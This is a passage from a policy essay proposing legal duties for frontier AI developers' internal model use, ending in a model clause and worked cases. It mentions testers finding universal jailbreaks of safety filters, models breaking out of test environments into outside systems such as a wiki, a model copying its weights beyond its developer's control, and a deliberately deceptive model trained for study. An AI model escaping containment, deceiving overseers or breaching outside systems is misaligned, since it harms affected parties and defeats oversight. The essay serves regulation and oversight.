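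Even these duties would burden a small laboratory, so they should apply only above a threshold. Notification costs a large developer almost nothing, but security is expensive. Kwon and Casper list disconnected development environments, special hardware to protect the weights, monitoring of insiders and checks on suppliers. They accept that these measures require significant investment and slow down deployment. They also point out that competition discourages companies from paying for them, because the first company with a powerful internal model gains an advantage that compounds. A rule that bound every developer would reduce the advantage of skipping them. Companies that already protect a public model could extend many of those measures to internal ones.

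The next objection is that reports expose secrets. California largely accepted it when amending SB 53. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the amendments removed assessments of internal models from public disclosures, leaving only confidential summaries for the state. They also limited some categories of safety incident to those that cause harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The state can also keep reports of harmless escapes confidential, which addresses most of the worry about competitors, so secrecy doesn't justify ignoring those escapes.

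Companies can also limit who sees sensitive details. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes publishing only general summaries and giving the details to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements. A company could delay announcing how an internal model relates to its public ones, so that competitors don't learn of a new training run months early. Maheshwari and colleagues want information about insider threats kept in a confidential annex, because it could show a malicious employee how to get around the controls. A regulator's files could attract thieves, so the first notice should contain little more than the developer's name, the model's dangerous abilities, its location and a person to call.

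In September 2026, US Senate negotiators were considering a broader basic duty that would make companies responsible for designing safe AI products (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, Reuters). The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A duty of care could cover a careless test, but perhaps not if it applied only to "products". Blocking a release would do nothing about a model that stays inside the company. If the override reached SB 53, it could remove some of the clearest duties on internal use in American law without replacing them.

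*Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that another group of senators wanted the Federal Trade Commission to enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. Either measure could close the gap only if it expressly stated that its duties apply before release.

### A time limit

The EU's pre-market exemption has no deadline. Adding one would force a company to decide whether it was still testing. EU chemicals law allows five years for product research, which would be far too long for AI. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. A six-month limit would be more sensible.

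A short time limit on an exemption could disrupt honest work, since a team may need years to understand how one model works. Renewal should therefore be automatic unless the regulator objects. Giving officials more discretion would also carry a political risk. Chan and colleagues warn that poorly designed controls could let a government slow research at every company except one it favours. Requiring officials to give written reasons that a court can review would make this harder.

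A deadline doesn't help if a model changes considerably in its second week. Maheshwari and colleagues would require a new risk report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* suggests reporting test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. A law could combine such reports with a six-month limit on the exemption.

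### When a company takes over a university's model

If a law exempts universities, a company could avoid it by having a university train a model and then taking the model. New York may still have such an exemption, because the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists one in the RAISE Act and none in California's SB 53. The transfer rule in New York's 2025 bill would not have prevented this, because a university could have kept one patent and licensed everything else to the company.

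A simpler rule would make anyone who receives a model responsible for their own use of it. This would cover sales, licences, joint projects and downloads. The AI Act already contains a similar rule. Wernick and Meding explain that the original provider isn't liable for the consequences if someone else substantially changes a high-risk system or puts a harmless one to a high-risk use.

The rule could be hard on an honest recipient. A hospital that adopts a published research model might have duties it couldn't meet, because only the university would know how the model was trained. Universities should therefore pass on their training and test records, and for dangerous models they should tell the regulator before the transfer. These steps would help little once the weights were public, because the university wouldn't know who had them.

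### What counts as "extensive" internal use

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act defines "extensively." Apollo Research's report *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes internal uses ranging from light help for staff to AI workers taking over whole jobs. It was also an early proposal for regular reports on internal models and for outside evaluation or oversight of them. The report acknowledges that people outside the companies know little about current practice, which makes it hard to say where "extensive" use should begin.

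*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes metrics, including how a company divides its computing power, how it uses AI in high-stakes decisions and what permissions its AI systems have. It recommends that governments collect some of these confidentially, possibly as industry-wide totals. Totals would help officials follow the trend, but a legal threshold needs each company's own figure. The EU's AI Office has also begun to follow the subject. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it gave the AI Act's Advisory Forum an overview of incidents and research automation in November.

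A workable definition of extensive use could consider both a model's permissions and how much it is used. Use would count as extensive once a model could start a training run, or change another powerful model's code, data or weights, without a person approving each step. This would cover a single agent with dangerous access, even if few people worked with it.

To limit volume, Kwon and Casper suggest a cumulative cap on inference, the computation a model uses when it runs. Suppose the cap is 10^22 operations a month. A model that uses 200 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) needs roughly 400 billion operations per token, so the company could generate or process about 25 billion tokens. Thirty researchers sharing these over 22 working days would each have about 38 million tokens a day, enough for heavy use of agents. Occasional questions would therefore stay well below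 the cap, but large-scale tests could exceed it, so computation inside an isolated test environment shouldn't count.

If a law covered only models available solely inside the company, a developer could avoid it by selling access to a few customers and claiming that its own use was no longer internal. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* includes models that are also available outside the company, provided they do privileged tasks. A company could also divide work among several variants to keep each under the volume limit. Adding up the computation of all variants from one training run would prevent this.

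Regulators can't check every part of such a definition. They could check computation against a data centre's records, but they would struggle to tell whether an engineer had reviewed a change or just clicked "approve". Kwon and Casper see the main trade-off as between tests based on function, which suit the problem but depend on what companies report, and numerical limits, which can be verified but may cover too much or too little. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, opposes copying SB 53 nationally, partly because the law lacks systematic verification.

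Better records would help officials check compliance. Kwon and Casper's options include logs that companies must keep for auditors, regular access for inspectors, fines linked to revenue, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent an internal system. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent evaluators could test systems before internal deployment, or work inside some companies as nuclear inspectors do at power plants. A duty that officials can only partly check is still useful if lying about compliance is risky and employees can safely report it.

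Strict duties on internal use could also lead developers to move their research abroad. Kwon and Casper mention the sanction of restricting a company's public releases until it shows that its internal systems comply. This would reduce the incentive to move if the rule covered foreign laboratories, because a company that moved its research agent overseas would still have to account for it before selling the resulting model at home. The sanction would work best in a large market. It would have no effect on a company that sold nothing there, which is why Chan and colleagues also want governments to develop international agreements and ways to verify them.

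### Safety researchers and outside evaluators

A law that bases duties on a model's abilities puts the most duties on the people who search hardest for dangerous abilities. Legislators should want this search to continue. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their safety filters. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* reports that the testers found several ways around the filters, including "universal jailbreaks". The companies then strengthened the filters.

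A protected route for safety research would state that nobody breaks the law merely by getting an AI model to show a dangerous ability in order to measure or prevent it. A company could abuse this by describing all its AI research as safety work. Britain's planned defence for people who test image models would prevent such abuse by requiring authorisation, but the officials who choose the testers could exclude their critics. Registration open to anyone who met the security duties would be fairer, though it would admit some people with poor judgment.

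Evaluators also need to be able to report what they find. The amendments to SB 53 removed contractors from its whistleblower protections, so someone who tests a model under contract may have less protection than an employee. A law could void any contract term that stops an evaluator from telling the regulator about a serious danger. Companies could still forbid evaluators from publishing trade secrets.

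### A model clause

The following clause is for a law on powerful AI models. The numbers are starting points that a regulator could adjust.

1. A model is "listed" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations. It is also listed if the developer has reason to believe that it exceeds freely downloadable models at breaking into well-defended computers, helping to make weapons of mass destruction or doing AI research without supervision.
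2. The developer of a listed model must always secure its weights and test environments and notify the regulator within 14 days of its becoming listed. If the model breaks into an outside system, or changes one that the developer's written plan does not name, the developer must report this within 72 hours of when it knew or should have known.
3. The other duties in this law do not apply while the developer uses a model only to study or test it, for science other than developing listed models, or internally but not extensively.
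4. Internal use is extensive if it affects people's legal rights, if the model can alter or train a listed model without human approval of each step, or if the model and its variants use more than 10^22 operations a month outside isolated tests.
5. For a listed model, the exemption in paragraph 3 lasts six months and renews unless the regulator objects with written reasons. It stops after a reportable event until the developer has explained and repaired the fault. If the developer reported late, the regulator must also consent.
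6. Publishing an unlisted model does not end the exemption. Anyone who receives a model owes the duties for their own use. A developer must tell the regulator before transferring a listed model.
7. Drawing out a dangerous ability to measure or prevent it is not in itself a breach. No contract may stop staff or evaluators from reporting a serious danger to the regulator.
8. This clause does not limit liability for harm.

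### The clause in five cases

Suppose a doctoral student trains a small model to grade essays, writes a paper and uploads both. The model isn't listed, so the student has nothing to file and can publish freely. A school that used the model to grade real pupils would have to meet the duties for that use. If the student instead trained a downloaded model on viral genomes and had reason to believe that it now surpassed other available models at helping to make a weapon, the student would have to secure it and notify the regulator, however little computation the work took. Many students wouldn't know what counts as "reason to believe", so the regulator should publish examples and let a university's safety office file the notice.

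A safety team might deliberately train a misaligned model that deceives its overseers, so that it can test ways of detecting the deception. If the model is small, it isn't listed. If the team starts with its company's strongest model, the basic duties apply, but the team doesn't have to reduce the deception it is trying to study. It also doesn't have to report lying inside the sandbox, because reporting depends on what happens to outside systems. The team can share a listed model with another laboratory after telling the regulator, but publishing the weights would end the exemption. That restriction would make the experiment harder for others to repeat.

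Suppose a company tests whether its new model can break into a practice network. It doesn't need a full risk assessment first, but it must already have secured the test environment. A badly isolated network would breach the law even if the model never left it. Without this duty, a careless company would face consequences only if its model happened to get out. Some tests need a live internet connection, like those the UK's AI Security Institute ran in July. For these, the company could name particular websites in its plan, but it would still have to report any break-in.

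The imaginary company's model from August is an internal AI research agent. The company trained it with 3 × 10^26 operations, so the regulator would have known about it since the spring. If the agent can launch training runs by itself, its use is extensive from the first day and all the duties apply. The company could delay those duties by having an engineer approve each step and keeping computation below the monthly limit. That would leave some valuable research exempt, but it would also slow the agent down and keep a person involved. The regulator could ask for the model's computing records when the exemption came up for renewal.

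*A model that leaves its test environment.* In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI would have had to file a report within 72 hours of when it should have noticed the break-in, even if poor monitoring delayed the discovery. The report would have covered both the released model and the unreleased one, regardless of whether either was on the EU market. Both would have lost their exemption until OpenAI repaired the fault. The German wiki takeover would also have been reportable, even though nobody showed any damage, because the agents changed a site that presumably wasn't in any test plan. The clause would be weakest against a model that copied its weights to servers its developer didn't control. The developer would still have to report the escape and could still be liable, but it might be unable to shut the copy down.
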